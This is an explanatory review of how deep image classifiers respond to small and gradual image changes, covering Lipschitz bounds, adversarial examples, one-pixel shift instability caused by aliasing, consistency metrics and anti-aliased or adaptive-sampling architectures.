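# How deep image classifiers respond to gradual changes in images: consistency, generalisation and abstraction

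## What it means for a classifier to respond gradually, and how this is measured

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as otter, golf ball or Tibetan terrier. The usual tool is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the network's settings, called weights, using a large set of labelled pictures. Many of the best-known networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1000 classes.

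Researchers mostly judge image classifiers by accuracy, the share of unseen test pictures that they label correctly. Accuracy scores each picture separately, so it does not measure how the output changes between two pictures that differ only slightly, for example because an otter has turned its head or the camera has moved by a pixel. A classifier that has learned what otters look like should hardly react to such changes, but its output should change along with the picture when the otter turns into something else. Testing this takes some care, because a change can be slight in the pixels or in what the picture shows.

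### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as a list of 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The first layer computes a new list from these numbers, the second computes another from the first layer's output, and so on. In a convolutional network, most layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever its pattern appears. Simple non-linear steps separate the filtering layers. A very common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

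The list of numbers at any layer is that layer's representation of the image. From the last representation the network computes one score for each class, the logits z₁ to zₙ, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. That class is the top-1 prediction. For two classes with logits of 2.2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.10. They depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities.

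The top-1 rule divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines the decision boundary as the union of these regions' borders. On the boundary, at least two classes tie for the highest probability. *Persistent Classification* (2024) notes that if there are only two classes, they can tie only where both have probability 0.5.

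### Continuity and steepness

A function is mathematically continuous if the change in its output can be kept as small as one likes by making the change in its input small enough, though the input change may have to be extremely small. Filters, ReLUs, softmax and the usual pooling steps (which merge neighbouring values) are all continuous, and so is any chain of continuous functions. Standard networks, as maps from pixel values to probabilities, are therefore continuous even before training, so the interesting question is how steeply their output changes.

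The Lipschitz constant answers it. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of images u and v:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖, over all u ≠ v

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and "sup" means the least upper bound. If the constant is K, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K × d. For a curve on graph paper, K is the steepest slope.

In a review of the subject, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list the constants of the usual building blocks. For a ReLU it is 1, and for softmax 1/2, where some earlier papers had given 1. For a layer of filters it is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply at most:

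Lip(f) ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₘ, for m layers

Deep networks can therefore compute very steep functions. Ten layers that each stretch by a factor of up to 3 allow a factor of up to 59,049 overall. A network reaches this upper limit only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues explain that self-attention, the central operation in a newer family of networks called transformers, has no single constant that holds for inputs of any size, because the bound grows with the input. Pixel values have a fixed range, however, so a finite constant still exists for actual images.

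Unlike a probability, a label cannot change by a small amount. If a photograph of an otter is blended step by step into a photograph of a golf ball, the label must switch somewhere between "otter" and "golf ball", and at that point an arbitrarily small change in the image alters it. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a classifier that maps a connected space of inputs to separate labels is continuous only if it gives every input the same label. *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) bases the claim in its title partly on the same fact. However, the theorem establishes only that a jump exists, not where it falls, so it does not excuse a real network whose label changes between two nearly identical photographs of one otter. The 2023 paper adds that computers resolve changes only down to some smallest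 step, so a steep enough slope looks exactly like a jump.

### The 2013 finding

Such slopes turned out to lie very close to ordinary photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to c(x + r) = l and all pixel values of x + r staying between 0 and 1

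Here c(x) is the top-1 prediction. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, but an approximate search succeeded on every image tested, for several small handwritten-digit networks, AlexNet (the ImageNet network of 2012) and a network of about a billion weights trained on YouTube images. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. In the paper's printed examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

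The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On the digits, computed changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still got 51% of them right. Changes computed for one digit network also caused errors in another trained on a separate half of the data. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged these changes to 0.1, the second network's error rate was 43%, while random noise of that strength caused an error rate under 3%.

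"Intriguing properties of neural networks" concludes that deep networks learn mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". Taken literally, this is wrong. The paper calculates an upper Lipschitz bound for each of AlexNet's eight convolutional and fully connected layers, with values between 2.75 and 11, and a function with a finite Lipschitz bound is continuous. Multiplied together, the bounds come to roughly 790,000 (leaving out the normalisation steps between layers), so "potentially very steep" would have been accurate.

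Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small Lipschitz bound rules out harmful small changes, but a large one does not show that they exist. Suppose the top logit leads the next by a margin g, and the logits as a whole have Lipschitz constant L. The gap between two logits can shrink at a rate of at most √2 × L, so no change shorter than g / (√2 × L) can flip the label. This also counts against their speculation that misclassified images might be rare yet dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Every correctly classified image whose top logit has a clear lead is surrounded by a ball containing no misclassified images, though the ball may be too small to be useful.

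Researchers have since learned to flatten networks by training them on such computed changes, a method called adversarial training. However, in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

### Pixel distance and meaning

The changes of 2013 were small in pixels and affected nothing that a person would care about. Other changes have only the first property, only the second, or neither.

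| | Meaning changes little | Meaning changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Small pixel distance** | A barely visible computed pattern on a photograph of an otter | Thin-rimmed glasses added to a face, when the classes are "with glasses" and "without glasses" |
| **Large pixel distance** | Two video frames of the same otter, a fifteenth of a second apart | A photograph of an otter replaced by one of a golf ball |

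Whether a change to an image is small depends on how it is measured. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured 10,000 pairs of video frames taken 66 milliseconds apart. The largest change in any one pixel averaged 213 out of 255, whereas studies of adversarial examples usually allow at most 16. A sharp edge that moves by one pixel is enough to turn a black pixel white. The glasses in *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (Huang, Mezzi and colleagues, 2024) alter few pixels but alter some of those strongly, so the change is small when averaged over the picture but large when measured by the largest change in any one pixel.

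Continuity and the Lipschitz constant, as defined above, are based on pixel distance. They give almost no guarantee for a shifted image or the next frame of a film, because these often differ greatly from the original in their pixel values.

A computer can calculate pixel distance, but somebody has to decide whether the meaning has changed. Experimenters do this in three ways.

**Human judgement.** In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), four experts reviewed 71,660 pairs of nearby video frames. They marked a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, a new background or a change in blur, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face appeared in only one frame. They looked at one pair at a time because people shown a whole series tend to miss large changes. They rejected about 19% of the pairs as dissimilar or wrongly labelled, which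 suggests that it is unsafe to assume neighbouring frames show the same thing.

The experimenter can construct the change, choosing a kind that should leave the class the same. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) moved or rescaled pictures by a single pixel. *An Experimental Study of Semantic Continuity for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Sang and colleagues, 2020) adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This method is easy to use and works on any picture, but the experimenter has to assume that the class stays the same. That assumption is safe for a one-pixel change but less safe for a strong change of hue, which can make a lemon look like a lime.

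Huang and colleagues used image generators with a numerical setting that gradually adds glasses to a face. Their definition requires a perfect observer to be more likely to see glasses as the setting increases. No such observer exists, so they used the generator as a substitute and manually removed any series that ended in an unconvincing picture. Even in a good series, the setting only gives the order of the images, so equal increases, such as from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.4, need not change the glasses by equal amounts.

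### Two meanings of semantic continuity

Two of these groups use the term "semantic continuity", and they mean different things by it. For Wu and colleagues it is a small response to a small change: if the meaning of the input changes very little, the output should change only weakly. Huang and colleagues ask for a response in the right order. Let θ be the control value that leads from class A to class B, and P_B(θ) the probability that the classifier gives to class B. Then their condition on the classifier is

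θᵢ > θⱼ implies P_B(θᵢ) > P_B(θⱼ)

A classifier's probabilities can follow the correct order without changing in small steps, and they can change in small steps without following the correct order. Suppose a generator gradually adds glasses over four images, and a classifier gives "with glasses" the probabilities 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99. These are in the correct order, but they jump by 0.96 between the second and third images. Another classifier gives 0.50, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.49, which change by only 0.01 at each step but do not rise consistently. When a change preserves the class, there is no correct order for the class probabilities to follow, so it is reasonable to require only small steps, whereas on a morph it is reasonable to require both properties.

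### The measures

In what follows x is an image, x′ a changed version of it, and y the correct label.

The simplest measure is the probability of a top-1 change, which Azulay and Weiss estimate over many pairs:

P(top-1 change) = P( c(x′) ≠ c(x) )

A flip between two classes that were nearly tied weighs as much here as a collapse from near certainty, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 does not register at all. For this reason they add the mean absolute change, where k is the class that came first for x:

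mean absolute change = average of | pₖ(x′) − pₖ(x) |

An average like this cannot distinguish many small fluctuations from a few sharp drops. It also depends on the network's overall confidence. Dividing all logits by 10 usually makes the average much smaller without changing any prediction.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, report the first of these quantities from the other side, as consistency:

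consistency = P( c(x′) = c(x) ) = 1 − P(top-1 change)

The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. A network that calls everything an ostrich has a consistency of 1.

Gu and colleagues bring the label in by asking how often the network is right on a neighbouring frame, given that it was right on the first:

accuracy on a neighbour = P( c(x′) = y | c(x) = y )

The measure includes only pairs of neighbouring frames where the network classifies the first frame correctly. Without this condition, plain accuracy would be the same on the first frames and their neighbours even if individual answers constantly changed between the two, because neighbouring frames are equally hard on average. The drawback is that a weak network is tested on an easier selection of pictures than a strong one, and the measure excludes changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

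Worst-case accuracy is stricter. Shankar and colleagues gather all the approved neighbours of a frame and count the frame as correct only if the network is right on every one of them. With V(xᵢ) for the allowed variants of the i-th of N images, and 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min over x′ in V(xᵢ) of 1[ c(x′) = yᵢ ]

This measure counts an image as a failure whether the network misclassifies one of its 20 variants or all 20. The score also depends on the number of variants. A network that is right 99% of the time on each of 20 variants would score only 0.82 if its errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so the drop is smaller in practice. Shifman and Weiss use a version that requires the answer to stay the same across variants, whether or not it is correct.

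All these measures look at the end of the chain. A stable label can sit on top of an unstable representation, because a representation may wander widely inside the region of one class. This matters when people reuse the representation for another task, such as image search. Shifman and Weiss therefore take the representation h(x), find the most similar picture among 1300 of the same class, and check whether x′ leads to the same one:

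nearest-neighbour consistency = P( nn(h(x′)) = nn(h(x)) )

The two kinds of consistency differ. For DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, one-pixel shifts left the label unchanged in 97.6% of cases but the nearest neighbour unchanged in only 84.8%. But the second figure depends on the collection of images searched. If the collection contains many near-duplicates, a tiny change in h(x) is enough to change the nearest neighbour, whereas if it is sparse, even a large change may not be. There is no agreed alternative yet. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three metrics for representations and examines which of five desirable mathematical properties each satisfies.

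Wu and colleagues measure at the logits, where z(x) is the whole list of scores:

squared logit distance = ‖ z(x′) − z(x) ‖²

The squared distance between two images' logits detects changes in the classifier's output long before the label changes. It has no natural scale, so a value of 40 means little without a comparison, such as the distance between two different photographs of the same class. It also includes changes that don't affect the probabilities. For example, adding 1 to each of 1000 logits gives a squared distance of 1000 but leaves the probabilities exactly the same.

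Rank correlation, finally, tests the order of the responses. Huang and colleagues apply it to explanations of a network's output, and it works equally well on the output itself. One ranks the images by the size of the change, ranks them again by the size of the response, and takes the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each image. Without ties, Spearman's coefficient for n images is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

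The rank correlation is 1 if the orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau, which is also used, counts pairs in the right and the wrong order. Ranks don't reflect the size of the changes, so the classifier that jumped from 0.02 to 0.98 gets a perfect score, as would one whose probabilities rose only from 0.500 to 0.503.

### One sequence, several verdicts

Azulay and Weiss show a real clip in which a tiny change in an otter's posture makes the network's score for the correct class drop sharply. The invented example below illustrates the same effect with five frames, all showing an otter, and two classes, otter and beaver.

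| Frame | Probability of otter | Prediction | Change from previous frame | Distance from frame 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | otter | – | – |
| 2 | 0.88 | otter | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.35 | beaver | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.86 | otter | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.84 | otter | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The top-1 prediction changes in 2 of 4 steps, so consistency from frame to frame is 0.5. If each later frame is compared with frame 1 instead, 3 of the 4 keep its label, and consistency is 0.75. The mean absolute change is (0.02 + 0.53 + 0.51 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.27, although each step is either 0.02 or above 0.5. Of the correctly classified frames, 1, 2 and 4 have a successor, which is also classified correctly in 2 of the 3 cases. Worst-case accuracy is 0 because frame 3 is misclassified.

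For the rank correlation, the four steps away from frame 1 have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the distances in the last column have ranks 1, 4, 2 and 3. The squared differences sum to 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which gives ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The probabilities determine the logits only if one logit is fixed. With the beaver logit held at 0, the squared logit distance from frame 1 is 0.04 for frame 2 and about 7.9 for frame 3. The table does not contain the representations required to compute nearest-neighbour consistency.

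The choice of frames matters as much as the choice of measure. Without frame 3, the probabilities fall gradually from 0.90 to 0.84, with perfect consistency and a rank correlation of 1. If only frames 1, 3 and 5 are used, the label changes at every step. Any experiment that samples a gradual change at intervals can miss a failure that falls between samples. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids sampling by solving for the exact points along a semantic change where two classes tie, the only points where the label can switch. It then reports the share of the whole range over which the original prediction holds. This method requires a formula for one class's lead over another at every point of the change, and no such formula is available for a film of an otter.

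## One-pixel shifts: how often the answer changes, and why

One pixel is the shortest distance a digital image can move without blending neighbouring pixels. People don't notice such a shift, and there were good reasons to expect that it would not affect convolutional networks either. These networks apply the same filters at every position in the image. Kunihiko Fukushima wrote of their forerunner, his neocognitron of the 1980s, that shifting the pattern did not affect the response of the last layer at all. Training also usually includes data augmentation, in which the software cuts out a square of random size and position each time it uses a photograph, so the same dog appears in many positions.

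Azulay and Weiss measured how well these two safeguards work. They tested six pretrained networks from two software packages on 1000 random ImageNet photographs: VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 from Keras, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch.

### Four ways to change a picture by one pixel

Photographs vary in size, but these networks need a fixed-size input, typically 224 by 224 pixels, so there are several ways to produce two inputs that are one pixel apart.

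In the crop protocol, Azulay and Weiss cut out a random square, as in training, and resized it to fit the network. They then moved the square diagonally by one pixel to make a second picture, so a new row and column of pixels entered at two edges while others dropped out. The embedding protocol avoids this change in content. They shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black canvas, and moved it there by one pixel. Because black surroundings are unusual, they repeated the test with the canvas filled with averages of nearby picture pixels, a simple form of inpainting. In the last protocol, they kept the small picture in place on its black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

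For five of the networks, the share of pictures whose top-1 prediction changed was as follows:

| Network | Shifted crop | Shift on a black canvas |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |

Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of shift to every picture, whereas Szegedy and colleagues searched for changes that would fool the network. This makes even a 6% rate of changed answers surprisingly high. The probabilities also moved noticeably, with a mean absolute change of 0.093 for the Keras ResNet50 on a black canvas and 0.04 for the PyTorch ResNet50 on crops.

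The same architecture can behave differently depending on who trained it. On crops, the Keras ResNet50 changed its answer more than twice as often as the PyTorch one, but the two versions of VGG16 were about equally stable. Shifman and Weiss later found that a ResNet-50 changed its answer 5.5% of the time under one-pixel crop shifts, which is close to the PyTorch figure.

### Convolution moves with the image, subsampling does not

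When an image moves one pixel to the right, the map of responses from a filter that detects dogs' eyes also moves one pixel to the right. This property is called equivariance. Many networks, including ResNet50, end with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its average over all positions. That average doesn't depend on where the responses occur. Apart from effects at the edges, a network built only from equivariant steps followed by global average pooling would therefore give the same output wherever the dog was, even for a picture unlike anything in its training data.

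Real networks also subsample. To save memory and computing time, a layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second position in each direction. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the effect with a row of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling with a stride of 2 takes the larger value of each successive pair, so the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts cyclically by one position, the values pair up differently and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The sum doubles from 2 to 4, so averaging over all positions at the end cannot remove the difference.

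A shift by two positions would have been harmless, since every pair would have stayed together. After a second layer with a stride of 2, only shifts by multiples of 4 are harmless, after a third only multiples of 8, and so on. Zhang observed this in a VGG network with five pooling layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Up to the first subsampling step, the feature maps moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only for even shifts, and each further step doubled the interval. Azulay and Weiss give a combined subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 60² = 3600 possible translations is exactly harmless.

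This pattern also appears in the networks' answers. Gu and colleagues found their networks more stable under shifts of exactly 4 or 8 pixels than under a shift of 1. But the networks were no more stable under a shift of 16 pixels than under a shift of 1, perhaps because the larger shift brings much more new scenery into the picture. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy in networks based on VGG recovers when the shift is an exact multiple of the pooling size.

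### When a layer can safely skip positions

Subsampling does no harm if the remaining positions can capture the finest detail in the map. By the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, samples determine a signal completely if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Coarser sampling turns fine patterns into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, a wave with 20 cycles across a row, sampled at 32 points, can give the same values as a wave with 12 cycles. When the image moves to the right, the false wave moves to the left, for the same reason that wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards.

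Azulay and Weiss build on an older idea from signal processing called shiftability. Suppose a layer keeps the response r(x) only at grid positions xᵢ. The response is shiftable if a fixed rule can interpolate all the discarded values from the ones the layer has kept:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) × r(xᵢ), for every x

The function B determines how much each kept value contributes at a given distance. By the sampling theorem, such a B exists when the grid is fine enough for the highest frequency in r. A short proof then shows that global pooling over the grid is invariant to shifts. Add up both sides over all positions x:

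Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) × r(xᵢ)

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) × Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)

Σₓ r(x) = K × Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The second line only changes the order of addition. In the third, K is the sum of B over all positions, which is the same for every grid point. Shifting the image does not change the sum over the full map on the left, so the sum over the kept values on the right cannot change either, although the individual values do. The proof does not account for the edges of the image, where a realistic shift brings in new content.

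This suggests a remedy, which is to blur each map before subsampling it. But a non-linear step usually follows, and Azulay and Weiss use a small numerical example to show how that step can undo the benefit. Take a map with a single response of 1, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and keep every second value:

| Step | Original position | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred map | 0 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 |
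| Every second value | 0 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) | 0 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) |
| Only values above 5 survive | 0 0 6 0 0 (sum 6) | 0 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) |

Azulay and Weiss keep the 6 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU applied after subtracting 5 would output 1 instead, but either way the feature is present at one position and absent at the next.

Even a perfect blur does not prevent this. An ideal low-pass filter removes every frequency above the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. In the first case, the kept values are then a single 1 among zeros. In the second, they form a long series whose two largest values are about 0.64. Both sets of values add up to 1, but any threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the single 1 and removes the entire second series.

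Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found both sources of error in trained networks. They calculated how quickly a network's output departs from the ideal as an image begins to move, and how much each layer adds to this error. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and non-linear steps. For a ResNet-50, the layers' shares were almost the same when the image rotated or changed size, which suggests that aliasing matters for gradual geometric changes in general. Removing aliasing helps, as *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) showed: a small standard transformer kept its label under 83.7% of random cyclic shifts, and a version designed to avoid aliasing kept it under 99.2%, with practically the same accuracy.

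Azulay and Weiss also looked for where in a network stability is lost. They attached a new final layer, called a readout, at various depths and trained it to classify ImageNet pictures from the representation there. Under one-pixel crop shifts, readouts from early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because an early readout is normally a much weaker classifier than the whole network, and weakness alone can make a classifier stable. However, Zhang's measurements, taken directly on the maps without a classifier, show the same step-by-step loss.

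### Invariance for familiar pictures only

Because of aliasing, the architecture doesn't guarantee that a classifier will give the same answer when an image shifts. A network could still learn from its training pictures to give the same answer at every position, and Azulay and Weiss asked why this doesn't happen. They argue that today's networks are partially invariant, meaning that they give the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy only if the pattern resembles their training data. A fully invariant classifier would do so for any pattern.

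ImageNet's photographs cover object positions and sizes unevenly because people compose their pictures. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the "Tibetan terrier" class and found that the distance between the eyes and the position of their midpoint were both far from evenly distributed. They then used the labelled boxes around objects to test all 1000 classes, and in more than 900, object position and size were strongly uneven (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Random cropping spreads the positions out somewhat, but with a subsampling factor of 60, covering every case would take 3600 shifted copies of each training picture, and far more if the network also had to learn rotations and changes of size.

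If invariance is only partial, it should weaken as pictures become less like the training data. Azulay and Weiss first varied the size of the embedded picture. At close to 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction about 10% of the time, and at around 100 pixels almost 30% of the time for the more modern networks. The networks' accuracy also fell, to below 50%, when pictures were shrunk to half their original size and placed in random positions, while three people tested on 200 pictures did as well as before.

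However, besides making a picture unusual, shrinking it makes a one-pixel shift larger relative to the object. It also squeezes the same outlines into fewer pixels, which leaves more fine detail for subsampling to distort. Some of the rise from 10% to 30% may therefore be due to aliasing rather than a lack of training.

The typicality experiment does not have this problem because it doesn't involve shrinking pictures onto a canvas. For each test picture, Azulay and Weiss found the 10 most similar pictures in the training set and used their similarity to measure how typical the test picture was. They then shifted crops by one pixel. The prediction almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but for the least typical ones the probability of a change was nearly 0.3.

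Unusual pictures also tend to be harder, so the network may have changed its answer more often on them because it was less confident. Azulay and Weiss found that low confidence did go with instability, but it seemed to predict instability less well than similarity to the training pictures did. In another experiment, they added random noise to a picture before taking the two crops, so that the noise shifted with the picture. Stronger noise made a change of label more likely. That fits partial invariance, but noise is also full of fine detail, which would make aliasing worse.

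The obvious remedy is more augmentation. Azulay and Weiss tried it on CIFAR-10 and concluded that it was a partial solution at best.

### The dispute over the canvas

Gu and colleagues object that embedding takes pictures well outside the training data. They trained 12 architectures on single frames from YouTube videos, once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights, and tested all 24 networks with shifted crops. The more accurate networks were clearly more stable. Gu and colleagues argue that this contradicts the claim that modern networks are less invariant to shifts than older ones. They also point out that failures become rarer in Azulay and Weiss's data as the embedded picture approaches its normal size.

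Azulay and Weiss accept that their networks never trained on embedded pictures. Their answer is that a fully invariant network would not need to.

Gu and colleagues have the better evidence on the trend. Azulay and Weiss compared only a handful of networks, and their crop results are inconsistent. VGG16 was much more stable than the more accurate ResNet50 in the Keras versions, but equally stable in the PyTorch versions. Gruver and colleagues examined hundreds of pretrained networks and also found that larger and more accurate ones followed shifts more faithfully, whatever their architecture. Some transformers followed shifts better than convolutional networks did, although nothing in their design favours this.

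The objection to the canvas is only partly right. In the PyTorch networks, embedding roughly triples the rate of changed predictions, from about 6% to about 19%, so the headline figure of 30% is a poor guide to ordinary photographs. But the 6% comes from crops that Azulay and Weiss made in the same way as training crops. The typicality experiment also used crops, and the rate for unusual pictures was still close to 30%. The average can therefore be low even if the network is often unstable on some pictures. Gu and colleagues deliberately matched their test frames to their training frames, which probably kept such pictures rare.

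### Searching for the worst shift or rotation

Azulay and Weiss tried one change per picture, while Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried many and counted the worst result. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size (24 pixels for ImageNet). These changes are large compared with a one-pixel shift, but people still recognise the object easily. Combining 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles gives 775 variants of each picture.

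A standard ResNet-50 classified 76% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 63% with random rotations and shifts, and its worst-case accuracy over the whole grid of rotations and shifts was 31%. For a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, the same three figures were 93%, 61% and 3%. Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was 45% with rotations alone and 60% with shifts alone.

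For many pictures, the angles that cause mistakes are scattered across the range with correct answers in between, so as a picture turns steadily, the network's answer can go from right to wrong and back. This also makes the worst variant hard to find by following the slope of the network's error, a method that works well for adversarial pixel changes. On ImageNet, that method reduced accuracy only to 63%, while taking the worst of 10 random variants reduced it to 48%.

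Rotating or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, which might have explained the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added black borders wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and trained networks on these bordered pictures. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15%, and for shifts alone it was 28%. These networks had been trained with black borders and still failed often when the picture moved, which is relevant to the dispute over embedding. But networks trained with black borders lost considerable accuracy when tested with mirrored ones, and vice versa, as one would expect if their invariance is only partial.

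Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data raised worst-case accuracy under such changes from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it rose only from 31% to 33%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 76% to 66%. Training on the worst of 10 random variants of each picture raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 53%, with no loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training against small pixel changes raised worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts only from 3% to 6% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26% to 1% on handwritten digits.

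## Networks designed to ignore shifts, and large models trained on more data

Subsampling can make a network's output change when an image shifts slightly, so the direct fix is to change how networks subsample. Several designs since 2019 do this, and some give the same label under practically every whole-pixel cyclic shift. They are less reliable when new scenery enters at one edge of the image, as when a camera turns. Other researchers have kept existing architectures and relied on much larger training sets.

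### Blurring between two steps

Early convolutional networks subsampled by averaging neighbouring values, a crude blur. Max-pooling replaced averaging because it gave better accuracy. Zhang pointed out that a network can use both max-pooling and blurring. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 first takes the larger value of each neighbouring pair at every position, then drops every second result. Only the second step makes the network sensitive to shifts, so the blur should go between the two steps.

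Max-pooling turned the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on the shift. The first step here turns the same row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring this with the weights 1, 2, 1 (divided by 4) gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second value leaves either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or four values of 0.75. Both add up to 3, so the average over all positions no longer depends on the shift.

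On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted crops of a photograph the same label 89.2% of the time. Adding a blur five values wide to the network raised this consistency to 91.3%, while doubling the number of layers instead raised it only to 89.8%. The blur also raised accuracy slightly, from 76.2% to 77.0%, which surprised Zhang because a blur throws information away. The blurred network's labels were steadier under noise, rotation and most other gradual changes in a standard test set, but not under changes of brightness.

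Zhang also let training adjust the weights of the blur. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed the same, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-value blur. Ordinary training rewards correct labels but doesn't reward labels that stay the same when the image shifts, so a network that could learn to be more consistent may not do so.

Later work refined the filter. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) found more high-frequency energy in deeper feature maps, so it blurs deeper layers more strongly. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that blurring like Zhang's reduces aliasing but does not eliminate it. It proposes a frequency-based pooling step and proves that the output shifts with the input.

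However, no filter solves the problem caused by non-linear steps. Azulay and Weiss say this is why they saw only a small improvement when they added blurring to ImageNet networks. On pictures unlike the training data, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' prediction up to 20% of the time.

### Letting the image choose the grid

A layer with a stride of 2 can keep the even positions or the odd ones, which gives four possible grids in two dimensions. An ordinary network always keeps the same grid. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) presents adaptive polyphase sampling, which adds up the squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest total.

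In the example above, the row after the first step was 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. One grid holds 0, 1, 0, 1, which totals 2, and the other holds 1, 1, 1, 1, which totals 4, so the layer keeps the four ones. If the row shifts by one position, the ones land on the other grid, and the layer keeps them there. The outputs for the original and shifted rows are therefore identical, apart from a possible shift, and remain so after a ReLU. The method does not blur the row, and the kept values can still contain aliasing, so a network can be invariant to whole-pixel shifts without being free of aliasing.

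Chaman and Dokmanić measured the consistency of several versions of ResNet-18. They used cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels on ImageNet and up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They also tested CIFAR-10 with random crops from images padded with black.

| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, cyclic | CIFAR-10, cyclic | CIFAR-10 upside down, cyclic | CIFAR-10, crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4% | 90.9% | – | 90.8% |
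| Standard, trained on shifted pictures | – | 97.8% | 84.9% | – |
| Five-value blur | 87.9% | 98.2% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive sampling and blur | 99.98% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |

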